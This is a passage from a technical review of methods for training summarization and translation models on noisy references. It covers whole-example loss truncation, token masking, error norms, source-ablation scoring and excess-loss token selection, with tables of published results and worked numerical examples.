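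The problem also occurs naturally in summaries of *New York Times* articles. Summaries of reviews often begin with the critic's name, as in "Jon Pareles reviews performance by Devo", but the text of the article doesn't include that name. A model trained on these summaries learned to supply one anyway, and credited Ben Brantley with a review by Peter Marks.

### The Gigaword audit

The main evidence for truncation's premise is an audit by Kang and Hashimoto, who checked whether 300 Gigaword headlines followed entirely from the text under them. 35% of the headlines contained a new fact. These had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts, so the highest losses were a good sign of unsupported content.

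Length could explain part of this difference. The losses appear to be totals for whole headlines, and an added fact usually makes a headline longer. For length to explain all of it, the unsupported headlines would have to be 1.67 times as long as the others, for example 15 tokens instead of 9, which seems too much. If they averaged 11 tokens, with the same loss per token as the supported headlines, their loss would be 25.1, only a third of the way from 20.5 to 34.3. Length therefore probably accounts for some of the gap but not most of it, though confirming this would require comparing losses per token.

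The gap is also too large to come from one added word. If a model assigns a 10% probability to a headline naming a day of the week, split evenly among the seven days, "Thursday" has a loss of about 4.2, well below the gap of 13.8. The unsupported headlines must contain several surprising tokens on average, or be harder to predict for other reasons.

The audit supports a cutoff at a very high loss better than it supports the drop fraction of 0.6 in the headline experiment. Kang and Hashimoto write that truncation after a hot start "primarily drops invalid references". But if 35 of every 100 headlines are unsupported and truncation drops 60, at most 58% of the dropped headlines can be unsupported. Even then, truncation would discard 38% of the sound headlines. A cutoff at a loss of 40 would be more precise, but it would probably miss most of the unsupported headlines, since their average loss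 is only 34.3.

### Five datasets with little difference in loss

Flores and Cohan tested the premise on the five datasets where they had found that truncation reduces unsupported content but leaves much of it. They started from a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum and trained it on each dataset for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They classed a reference text as noisy if their software found an unsupported entity in it, such as a name or date.

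Before this training, loss did not help identify the noisy references, which had slightly lower average losses than the clean ones on four of the five datasets. After one epoch, the noisy references had higher average losses on all five. The differences were statistically significant, but the two distributions overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly. The table gives average losses per token after that epoch. The last two columns compare entities within the noisy references.

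| Dataset | Noisy references | Clean references | Unsupported entities | Supported entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

Except on XSum, high loss marks unsupported entities much more clearly than it marks the references that contain them. This makes sense because the model can copy a supported name from the source but has to guess an unsupported one. On Cochrane, the difference in loss was large even before fine-tuning (2.45 against 0.60). But entities make up only a small share of the tokens, so averaging over the whole text hides most of the difference.

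The average losses for whole references look odd. Before fine-tuning they ranged from 8.4 to 19.2, although guessing uniformly among BART's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. The highest was for XSum, the one dataset the model had already been trained on. After an epoch, XSum's average was about 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of 95% per token, far too high for a journalist's free choice of words. Most likely, these averages include padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length. A model gives padding a very low probability before it is trained to predict it and a very high one afterwards. Padding would dilute any difference between noisy and clean references. After training, it would also leave long references with a higher average because they contain less of it, so part of the remaining difference may only reflect length. The test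 therefore probably understates how well a properly measured loss could detect noisy references. The figures for entities don't have this problem.

XSum is the clearest counterexample, since its unsupported entities had a lower loss than its supported ones. This is probably because the model had already trained on these references and had time to learn their unsupported names. Before the extra epoch, the losses on the two kinds of entity were nearly equal, at 1.87 and 1.93. Training on the references doesn't explain why the loss then fell further on the unsupported ones. Some of them may be easy to guess, like the first name of a famous politician whose surname is in the article.

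The experimental setup also put truncation at a disadvantage. Kang and Hashimoto warn that losses are uninformative early in training, but Flores and Cohan trained for only one epoch and updated the cutoff every 1,000 examples. MedEasi has 1,397 training examples, so its cutoff changed once. Noisy references could also outnumber the examples that truncation drops. In samples of 100 test references, the number with an unsupported entity ranged from 14 on ASSET to 83 on XSum. If the cutoff was the 80th percentile of losses, as their description of the method suggests, even a perfect ranking would have left 63 noisy references among every 80 kept on XSum.

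### Using entities to choose what to drop

Since the signal is in the entities, Flores and Cohan tried a cutoff based on the summed loss of the entity tokens alone. It still drops the whole reference text. They also tried cleaning the data before training, without using the loss, by removing either every sentence with an unsupported entity or the whole example. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one unsupported entity.

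| Dataset | Loss truncation | Entity cutoff | Drop sentences | Drop examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

The entity cutoff did best on Cochrane, but it lowered ROUGE-L to 21.8, after truncation had already lowered it from 44.7 to 37.6. It also lowered QuestEval, an automatic score that compares texts using questions about them, to 0.446, from 0.546 with ordinary fine-tuning. The outputs may be losing detail because the cutoff adds up the losses of all the entities. On Cochrane's averages, ten supported entity tokens have a total loss of 3.3, and a single unsupported one has a loss of 1.6. The cutoff can therefore be more likely to remove a detailed, fully supported summary than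 a vague one with an invented date.

A summary can score better on this measure by leaving things out, as one sample output shows. The review of the pregnancy treatment had found one small trial with 34 women. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a summary that mentioned the trial but added an invented date. The truncated model's summary had no date, but it also left out the trial. It opened by saying that the review had found no trials of one version of the treatment "outside of clinical trials". That sentence makes no sense, but it isn't counted as an error because it contains no unsupported entity.

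On CNN/DailyMail, dropping sentences worked far better than truncation, with a rate of 32.0% instead of 58.8%. It also raised ROUGE-L to 34.5, from 29.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. This method kept 285,160 of the 287,113 training examples, whereas dropping whole examples kept only 187,465 and barely lowered the rate. Cleaner references can't fully explain the difference, because both methods removed every unsupported entity that the software detected. Dropping sentences also shortens the references, and shorter outputs have fewer chances to include an unsupported name, which may explain part of the improvement.

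XSum summaries usually have only one sentence, so the two cleaning methods left almost the same data, with 110,754 and 110,745 examples. Around 70% of the outputs still contained an unsupported entity, even though the software had found none in the remaining references. The model had presumably learned to add such details in its earlier training on XSum, and one epoch on cleaner data did not undo this. Ladhak and colleagues instead removed about 23,000 references with unsupported names from a set of *New York Times* summaries, then trained a BART model on the rest. The share of outputs with such names fell from 18.1% to 7.1%, and ROUGE-L did not fall. So removing flawed references can work well if it happens before the model learns from them, which is also a reason to be cautious about a long hot start.

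Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. The comparison between the two cutoffs is also uneven, because Flores and Cohan used a "truncate rate" of 80% for ordinary truncation on every dataset but 40% for the entity cutoff on ASSET, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On ASSET, the entity cutoff has a ROUGE-L score of 45.1, while every other method in the comparison scored above 77. This score and the SARI score (a measure of simplification quality) are both identical to those for MedEasi, so they are probably a copying error. The entity cutoff's effect on these scores for ASSET is therefore unknown.

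Matching entities is itself an unreliable way to find flaws. It misses a false statement if the source contains the names in it, and it flags a true fact that the source omits. Dropping the flagged examples removed 93% of the Cochrane training set, leaving 245 of 3,568, but Flores and Cohan found unsupported entities in only 68 of the 100 Cochrane references they sampled, after discounting common words like "disease" that the medical software had mistaken for entities. The software also seems to have missed real cases. A model trained after sentence dropping still wrote that its evidence was up to date at 31 December 2017, and it probably learned to write such statements from Cochrane sentences that the filter had left in.

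### Planted errors

Researchers can add flaws to a text instead of having to find them. In *Don't Take It Literally*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured how a fixed translation model's loss changed as they shuffled words in the target text, repeated them or replaced them with blanks. A few such edits raised the loss sharply. This supports truncation's premise for errors that a model does not expect.

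They then trained BART on 29,000 German–English image captions with the same kinds of errors planted in the English text, and tested it on clean captions. They tried truncation both with and without a period of ordinary training first. Truncation sometimes did slightly better than ordinary training when the text was clean or had light to moderate errors, but it did badly when the errors were heavy.

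Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that truncation ignores high-loss data, and very noisy data often have high losses. A second reason is that models learn frequent errors, which then stop producing high losses. Models trained with the ordinary loss on captions with repeated words learned to repeat words. Suppose that each word has a one in ten chance of appearing twice. A model that has learned this has a loss of 2.30 on a repetition and 0.11 where there is none. If the chance is one half, the loss is 0.69 either way, so it no longer distinguishes the errors. And when nearly all of the references contain errors, dropping whole examples can't leave a clean set.

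### Loss as an error detector

Using high loss to find errors is common beyond loss truncation. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025), a study of models trained on instructions about images, ranks samples by perplexity and treats those with higher perplexity as more likely to be corrupt. Perplexity rises with the average log loss.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested how well a high loss identifies wrong labels at different stages of training. They fine-tuned image classifiers on datasets where they knew which labels were wrong, and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After two epochs, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones well. After 40 epochs, the models had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, and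 the AUC on the noisiest human labels, 40% of them wrong, was 0.76 for one model and 0.74 for another.

The results on text were worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, including Qwen3-1.7B, to classify news stories and sentences with about 40% of the labels wrong. At the end of training, the loss and the other standard scores had average AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for detecting the wrong labels. Their own score reached 0.72. It compares which of the model's weights an example's gradient would change and ignores the size of the gradient, which shrinks as the model fits the label.

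They also removed the images with the highest loss and retrained. On average, 75% of the removed images had wrong labels, compared with 94% when they removed the same number using their own score. Retraining after using their score also produced more accurate models (90.2% against 85.8%). The underlying problem, which *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) also describes, is that models trained with cross-entropy tend to fit the wrong labels, which makes those labels harder to detect.

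Together with Kang and Hashimoto's warning about the start of training, this suggests that the loss is most informative for a limited period, after the model has learned the task and before it has fitted the errors. The best length for a hot start would then depend on how often the model sees each example and how regular the errors are. Classification is also the easier case, since each input has one right label. In free text, the loss depends partly on how many good ways there are to write the same thing.

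For generated text, Ladhak and colleagues found a way to get more out of the loss, though it needs some human help. Their method has four steps:

1. They collect a few outputs with the same kind of error, and correct each one by hand.
2. They train one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected outputs, and another copy on the wrong ones.
3. They score each training example by its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second. A high score means that the example fits better with the error than with the correction.
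4. They train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank the whole dataset.

With five corrected outputs for each swap, the method found the planted country and city swaps almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.98 and 1.00. It was much weaker on real errors, with AUCs of 0.75 for unsupported names in the *New York Times* summaries and 0.65 for errors in the E2E restaurant descriptions. Still, removing the 50,000 *New York Times* examples that it ranked highest cut the share of outputs with unsupported names from 18.1% to 5.2%, while ROUGE-L fell from 44.5 to 42.5. The experiments did not include the plain training loss as a baseline. But in a test on one of the planted swaps, the method lost most of its precision without the comparison between the two copies, which means that much of the useful information was in how the loss changed rather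 than how high it was.

None of these tests checks whether detectors confuse errors with rare but correct content. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* gives some indication that they do. Its researchers examined sentences that three detection methods had all marked as noise, and found nothing suspicious in 38.7% of the English sentences and 33.1% of the French ones. The rest included well-formed but unusual sentences, such as lists of names or technical terms.

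Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that measures of how early or confidently a model learns an example do not separate wrong labels from rare examples well. They trained a model on half of the data until it had learned every label, continued training on the other half, and recorded when it forgot each example from the first half. The model forgot wrong labels quickly and rare examples slowly. On images with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time identified the wrong labels with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for the measures based on learning. Removing the examples that the model learned last made the classifier worse, while removing those it forgot first could improve it. In a test on sentences from film reviews, the first ones BERT forgot were all mislabeled, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly",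 which was labeled negative.

Maini and colleagues assigned most of their wrong labels at random, so training on the second half of the data did not reinforce them. A regular error would recur in both halves. If the Cochrane summaries were split the same way, the second half would still contain the stock phrase with its unsupported date, so continued training on that half would not cause a model to forget it.

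## Dropping single tokens instead of whole examples

Most flawed reference texts are sound apart from a few words. Dropping the whole text wastes the sound part, and the average loss often fails to show which texts to drop. Several methods therefore choose individual tokens to train on, some using the loss and others using different evidence.

### Three wrong words in twenty

Suppose that a 20-token summary contains three wrong tokens. The model gives each of them a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0, and gives each of the other 17 a probability of 0.61, for a loss of 0.5. The average loss is

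$$\frac{17 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 3.0}{20} = 0.875$$

A summary with no wrong tokens would have an average loss of 0.5. The loss on a wrong token is 2.5 higher than on a right one, but the averages of the two summaries differ by only 0.375, and with a single wrong token they would differ by 0.125. Ordinary differences in style can have a larger effect. If a journalist paraphrases freely, so that each token has a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.61, the average loss of a summary with no errors rises to 0.92. That is above the 0.875 of the summary with errors, so a cutoff would drop the correct summary first.

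Averaging does even out chance variation. If token losses varied independently, averages over 20 tokens would have less than a quarter of the spread of single-token losses, which would partly offset the smaller gap. But a summary that paraphrases tends to have higher losses throughout, and averaging does not remove that variation. Even when the cutoff removes the right summary, it discards 17 sound tokens along with the three flawed ones.

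### Copying first, unsupported facts later

Goyal and colleagues applied the cutoff to single tokens after studying what summarization models learn earlier and later in training. They fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, BART and PEGASUS, on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum (a set of media interviews with summaries). At ten points in training, they generated summaries for 800 articles and measured how many of each summary's word sequences also appeared in its article.

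At first the models mostly copied from the source articles. On XSum, BART's copying fell close to the references' low level within the first tenth of training. Its ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words shared with the reference, kept rising after that, from 41.9 to 44.7, but its rate of factual errors also rose. Stopping early would therefore have avoided some errors and lowered the score, although part of that score may come from unsupported words that happened to match the reference.

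Their algorithm keeps the two phases of loss truncation, but in the second phase it masks each token whose loss is above a cutoff based on the last 10,000 tokens.

Goyal and colleagues trained BART on XSum for 10,000 steps, using ordinary training for the first 5,000 and then dropping the half of the tokens with the highest loss. They trained another model on the same schedule but dropped the half of the summaries with the highest average loss. According to an automatic checker, the token-level model made fewer factual errors than one with ordinary training, while the summary-level model was no better. The token-level model did not achieve this by copying more, and its ROUGE scores were comparable. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the summary-level version failed because it averages the loss over all the words in a summary, and an XSum summary might have only three or four wrong words out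 of 20.

By the same estimate, at most four of the ten tokens dropped out of 20 are wrong, so at least six are correct. The model had already trained on such tokens for 5,000 steps, which may be why dropping them did little visible harm.

### The flanker

One of Goyal and colleagues' training examples is about a rugby player. According to the reference summary, "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" has signed a two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018". The article quotes Lam on staying at Bristol, but they found no support in it for his position, his first name, the club's division or the contract's end date.

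BART's vocabulary splits "flanker" into "flank" and "er". Once truncation begins, the algorithm drops "flank", which the model cannot get from the article, but keeps "er", which the model predicts with high confidence after "flank". The algorithm likewise drops "two" but keeps "year". The model therefore keeps learning to finish the word "flanker" after it stops learning to start it. This is mostly harmless, since the ending only matters if the model writes "flank" first.

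The algorithm also dropped "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018", as intended for a summarizer that should stick to its source. These details were presumably correct, but the source didn't support them. The algorithm dropped some supported words too. "Bristol" had a loss above the cutoff soon after truncation began, perhaps because a summary can open in many ways, and "club" was above it at a later check. Even "two" is debatable, because Lam, who is 28 in the article, talks about playing for two more years.

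### Dropping the easy tokens

Goyal and colleagues also tried the reverse, dropping the tokens with the *lowest* loss, because BART kept copying more than the references do on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, however long it trained. They trained it normally for 3,000 steps and then dropped low-loss tokens for another 5,000, with the cutoff at the 20th percentile. Copying fell sharply once the dropping began and came close to the references' level. Starting from a BART model that already wrote freely worded XSum summaries did not achieve this, because the model went back to copying after a little ordinary training.

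In one example, the reference says the Milan goalkeeper Dida was "partially successful" against a two-match ban. Late in training, the algorithm drops "goalkeeper" and the player's name, which the model can copy. It trains on "partially" and "successful", which require a judgment about the article.

The researchers treated high-loss tokens as likely errors on XSum and as the part most worth learning on the other two datasets. They based this choice on what they knew about the datasets, because the loss alone gives no reason to prefer either reading. The choice also has a drawback, because the datasets with more freely worded summaries tended to have higher error rates.

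### What masking leaves in the context

Both rules exclude masked tokens from the loss but leave them in the context for later tokens. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured how much harm wrong tokens do as context. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in web text, either with random tokens or with tokens that a language model predicted were likely given the preceding text. They then trained GPT-2-large from scratch with the replacements only as prediction targets, only as context, or as both, and measured how much worse each model predicted clean text.

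Random tokens did more damage than plausible words as targets, but less as context. When the replacements served as both, the two kinds did similar damage. This is a problem for loss-based masking because a loss cutoff is most likely to miss plausible errors, and much of their damage comes through the context, where masking has no effect.

Yuan and colleagues tested this directly by masking every plausible replacement, using their exact positions. This recovered none of the damage. GPT-2 did 13% worse than without masking, and SmolLM2 was unchanged. Masking also removed a tenth of the training targets, which may explain why GPT-2 did worse. They then used the same positions differently, keeping every token in the loss but adding a learned mark to the input wherever a token was unreliable, so that the model could take this into account when predicting what came next. This recovered 39% of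 the damage for GPT-2 and 41% for SmolLM2.

Reference texts may be a milder case. The replacements in this experiment ignored the words after them, whereas a journalist who adds an unsupported detail writes the rest of the sentence to match. In a further test with replacements that did fit the following text, making a word more predictable slightly reduced the damage it did as context. The experiment also measured how well the model predicted clean text rather than how many errors it generated, and masking did reduce generated errors on XSum. Still, masking alone gave no benefit in this experiment, even with perfect knowledge of which tokens were wrong.

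### Error Norm Truncation

A low probability on the reference token can mean that the model sees many good options, or that it expects one particular other word. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, use the model's whole predicted distribution to tell these apart. They measure its distance from a distribution that puts all the probability on the reference token $y$:

$$\text{error norm} = \sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2}$$

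The terms under the root are the squares of $p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=y]$, the derivative of the log loss with respect to each logit, so the error norm is the length of the gradient. The norm is zero for a perfect prediction and reaches its maximum, $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), when the model assigns all probability to a different token.

Take a reference token with a probability of 0.05. If the remaining 0.95 is spread evenly over 19 other tokens, each of them also has 0.05, and the error norm is

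$$\sqrt{0.95^2 + 19 \times 0.05^2} = \sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97$$

If all of the remaining 0.95 is on one other token, it is

$$\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.95^2} \approx 1.34$$

The log loss is 3.0 in both cases, so loss truncation cannot distinguish them. Squaring the differences does distinguish them, whereas summing their absolute values would give $2(1-p_y)$ in both cases. Li and colleagues prove that this sum is the same for any two tokens with the same loss.

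One version of the method drops the 10% of tokens with the highest error norm. Another drops every token whose error norm is above a fixed threshold, and the paper tries 1.35, 1.38 and 1.4. The fixed threshold needs no hot start, because a new model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. Its error norms are therefore all close to 1, and truncation begins only when the model becomes confident. Since the norm can't exceed $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)$, even the lowest threshold drops a token only if its probability is below about 0.045. The second case above would narrowly avoid being dropped.

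### Untranslated sentences

Li and colleagues tested the method on a million English–French sentence pairs, to which they added pairs whose "French" side was a copy of the English. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over three runs.

| Untranslated pairs, relative to clean data | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
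| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

With the most untranslated text, Error Norm Truncation scored 3.8 points higher than ordinary training and 3.0 higher than loss truncation. TaiLr, a method that gives less weight to improbable tokens, scored 30.3. With only 10% untranslated text, ordinary training did best. When Li and colleagues instead added pairs with shuffled French words, the differences were smaller. At the 50% level, ordinary training scored 35.5, loss truncation 35.7 and Error Norm Truncation 36.4.

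The comparison with loss truncation changes both the score and the unit dropped, since loss truncation drops whole sentences by loss and the other method drops tokens by error norm. A separate translation test used each score to drop whole sentences. With 60% of the sentences removed, dropping by error norm did 0.88 points better than dropping by loss, which did about 1.55 points better than dropping at random. The error norm is therefore the better score, but the loss already provides much of the gain over random dropping.

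The method helped surprisingly much with the untranslated pairs. At the 50% level these pairs made up a third of the data, but the method dropped only a tenth of the tokens, so most of the copied English must have stayed in training. The likely explanation is that a model trained to produce French gives the first English word a very low probability, but after a few English words it can predict that the copying will continue. Dropping the first token stops the model from learning to begin a copy, and what it learns about continuing one then matters little. As with "flank" and "er", masking works well when a model has to make one improbable choice before it can make the rest of the error.

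The gains on summarization were small. On CNN/DailyMail, dropping a fixed share of tokens raised a variant of ROUGE-L for longer summaries from 39.0 to 39.6 with a small T5 model, and from 40.4 to 40.7 with BART. BART's ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs, fell from 20.6 to 20.3. Li and colleagues expect less benefit on clean, curated data. The scores also measure only overlap with the references, so they could miss an improvement in accuracy.

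### When the model is confident and the reference is right

A high error norm shows that the model expected a different token, but that expectation may be wrong. Suppose an article correctly reports that patients on a new drug had shorter survival than those without it, and the model, having seen many reports of successful drugs, gives "longer" a probability of 0.95 and "shorter" 0.05. The error norm of "shorter" is 1.34, the same as it would be if the patients had survived longer and the journalist had written "shorter" by mistake. Unlike a loss cutoff, an error norm cutoff keeps rare correct tokens where many words would fit, but it still drops correct tokens that contradict a strong expectation, which are among those the model could learn the most from.

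The method can also miss clear fabrications. In the Cochrane summaries, the stock phrase "The evidence is current to" introduces a date that the source does not contain. If the model spreads its probability evenly over $n$ options, the error norm is $\sqrt{1-1/n}$, which is 0.96 for twelve possible months and 0.95 for ten possible years, both below the error norm of a model that has learned nothing.

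An added fact is easier to catch if the model expects no fact at all. In the headline that ends in "Thursday", if the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the headline ending before that word and splits the other 0.1 evenly among the seven days, "Thursday" has an error norm of 1.34. Li and colleagues marked the exact words in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 Gigaword headlines that the article did not support. The supported and unsupported words overlapped less in error norm than in loss, possibly for this reason.

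### Masking the uncertain tokens

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, EKSFT. It masks tokens where the model's prediction has high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many options, and tokens where the prediction has moved far from that of the original model. In the two cases above, the entropy is 3.0 when the probability is spread over 20 tokens and 0.2 when one rival has 0.95. Based on entropy alone, EKSFT would therefore mask the first token and train on the second, the reverse of Error Norm Truncation.

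The two methods have different aims. EKSFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning, where the model has to try varied solutions. Training on one choice at an uncertain point makes the others less likely, so EKSFT does not train on such points. Neither of its two measures depends on which token the reference contains, so the method does not check for errors. Its training data consisted of 3,000 worked solutions to math problems, taken from a set that already excluded wrong ones.

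On four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-8B solved an average of 39.1% of problems per attempt after ordinary fine-tuning and 43.1% after EKSFT. Reinforcement learning on a further 43,000 problems raised these averages to 48.3% and 51.1%. The gap between the two methods was wider in the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, 72.7% compared with 78.3%, as one would expect if EKSFT preserves variety.

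EKSFT's gains come partly from two terms it adds to the loss, which keep the masked predictions varied and close to the original model. Without these terms, and before reinforcement learning, the average per attempt was about 41.3% for the 8B model, which is still a gain. For the 4B model it was 39.4%, lower than the 41.0% from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Testing whether a word depends on the source

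All of the scores so far come from how the model predicts a token given the full input. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, instead ask how much the prediction depends on the article. Their method, MUFASSA, scores a summary token $y_t$ by

$$m(y_t) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - p'(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})$$

where $\tilde x$ is a damaged copy of the article $x$ and $p'$ comes from a summarizer trained on damaged articles. If the token is just as probable without the relevant information, the article probably didn't supply it. The damage depends on the kind of word. For names, the method blanks out all the names in the article. For verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, it shuffles the words, and for most other words it removes the article altogether.

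One example is a summary about Kezia Dugdale, the leader of Scottish Labour. Cao and colleagues mark her first name as unsupported by the article. "Kezia" has a probability of 0.924 with the article and 0.949 with the names blanked out, for a score of −0.025. The verb "make" has a probability of 0.168 with the article and 0.008 with its words shuffled, for a score of 0.160. The log losses are 0.08 for "Kezia" and 1.78 for "make", so a loss cutoff would drop "make", the supported word, first. Like the entity-based cutoffs, the method tests for missing support, and an unsupported word can still be correct, as "Kezia" is here.

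Rare correct words can still score low, because a token's score can't exceed its probability given the full article. If a model gives "Peeblesshire" a probability of 0.05 when the article names the county and almost zero otherwise, the score is only about 0.05, close to that of an unsupported word. The score doesn't reflect that the article made the word many times more probable, because the method subtracts the two probabilities instead of dividing them.

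After three epochs of ordinary training on XSum, Cao and colleagues used the scores either to mask the low-scoring tokens or to delete them from the reference so that the model didn't read them at all. They call the second method "word truncation". In one summary, for example, it shortens "A 90-year-old man" to "A man". Three annotators then rated each of the summaries generated for 80 articles on a scale from 1 to 5.

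| Training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.32 | 3.22 | 5.00 |
| Masking by loss | 3.41 | 3.17 | 4.97 |
| Masking by source test | 3.45 | 3.21 | 4.97 |
| Deleting by source test | 3.59 | 3.35 | 4.92 |

Selecting tokens by the source test instead of by loss made little difference to the ratings as long as the tokens stayed in the context. Deleting them helped more, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that the context matters. One article in the test reports that the Welsh rugby player Hallam Amos needs a shoulder operation. Ordinary fine-tuning and masking by loss both produced summaries in which Amos misses the Six Nations, a tournament the article does not mention. Masking by the source test produced "the rest of the season" instead, which is also unsupported. The model had evidently still learned to expect a phrase of this kind. After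 training with deletion, the summary described Amos only as injured.

Deleting only part of a phrase can break a sentence, and the coherence ratings fell slightly. Deletion also did no better than masking when Cao and colleagues generated short biographies from tables of facts.

### Learning to recognize wrong tokens

Neither masking nor deletion teaches a model that a word is wrong. Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL), a method that Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, trains on the wrong words as well, but as examples to recognize. It has three steps:

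1. Start with texts that contain planted errors, so that the label of every token, correct or corrupted, is known.
2. Attach a small classifier to the model's internal state and train it to predict each label, together with a small set of added weights inside the model (a LoRA adapter).
3. Discard the classifier, merge the added weights into the model and generate text as usual.

The model is not trained to predict the next token. Huang and colleagues propose that the added weights learn to detect signs of an error and shift the model's internal state in response. In support of this, they found that pushing the state further in the learned direction, or in the opposite direction, changed how factual the summaries were.

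They tested three models on 11 summarization datasets not used in training, and used an automatic checker to score how well the source supported each sentence. Qwen3-8B scored 0.873 with TOPL and 0.851 with ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.840 and 0.822. The difference was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.862 and 0.856. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the wrong tokens, did slightly better on that model, at 0.866. TOPL also did best at translating texts from a new source into and out of languages used in training.

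Training only on the correct tokens made the results clearly worse, even with slightly more tokens in total, so the incorrect tokens carry information that masking would remove. With random labels, Qwen still improved on the original model while the other two models got much worse, so part of Qwen's gain may have nothing to do with recognizing errors.

The labels come from planted errors, so a correct word is not labeled wrong just because it is rare. The classifier could still learn to associate unusual words with errors if the planted errors tend to be unusual words, and the experiments do not test for this.

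### Masking poor decisions

In training data for AI agents, the unit that matters is often a decision, which can span several messages. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 complete records of agents training other models, including failed attempts. They used GLM-5.3, a large language model, to judge the analysis, choice and execution behind each decision, with three votes on each. They then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the records, masking the loss on every message linked to a decision that failed the check but keeping those messages in the context. Keeping mistakes in the context makes more sense here than in a summary, since an agent can learn to fix a mistake only if it can read the mistake.

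To test the result, they gave the agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model, and scored that model on six benchmarks:

| Training of the agent | Share of tokens in the loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GLM-5.3) | – | 36.56 |
| All messages | 100% | 45.61 |
| Masking after tool failures | 89% | 45.12 |
| Masking less important steps | 77% | 43.21 |
| Masking poor decisions | 75% | 48.24 |

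Most of the improvement came from training on the records at all, and masking poor decisions added another 2.63 points. The other two masks did worse than no mask, so removing a quarter of the tokens does not help by itself. A failed command is a poor guide to whether a decision was bad, because a sensible experiment can fail and a badly chosen one can run without errors. The training data overlap with one benchmark, the coding test HumanEval, but masking poor decisions also beat full training on the other five.

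The mask removes far more than the poor decisions. Only 7.6% of the decisions were problematic, but a message often involves several, and one problematic decision masks the whole message. The mask also removes messages with no identified decision. The procedure doesn't penalize decisions for being improbable, but it relies on GLM-5.3's judgment, so it would mask an unusual but sound decision that the model misjudged.

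## Selecting tokens by comparing two models

A high loss on a token has several possible causes, so it does not show whether a model could learn to predict that token. *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model, trained on text chosen for its quality, to try to identify the learnable tokens. Its method, selective language modeling, trains mainly on tokens that the second model predicts better than the model in training does.

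The method is meant for continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains on billions more tokens of web text. This text has no separate input, so the model should learn to predict every token on a web page.

### Excess loss

The method has three steps:

1. Train a scoring model on a small set of curated text with the ordinary loss.
2. Run the scoring model over the large web corpus and record its loss on every token.
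3. Train the main model on the corpus. In each batch, rank the tokens by excess loss, and mask all but the top 60% (for a 1.1-billion-parameter model) or 70% (for a 7-billion-parameter model).

The excess loss of a token $x_i$ is the main model's loss minus the scoring model's loss, which equals the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

$$L_\Delta(x_i) = L_{\text{train}}(x_i) - L_{\text{score}}(x_i) = \log \frac{p_{\text{score}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

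In the main experiments, both models start from the same base model, so at first the excess loss reflects only what the scoring model learned from the curated text. As the main model trains, a token loses priority once the main model predicts it about as well as the scoring model does.

Take four tokens with these losses:

| Token | Training loss | Scoring loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
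| Typo | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable step in a solution | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Rare true name | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

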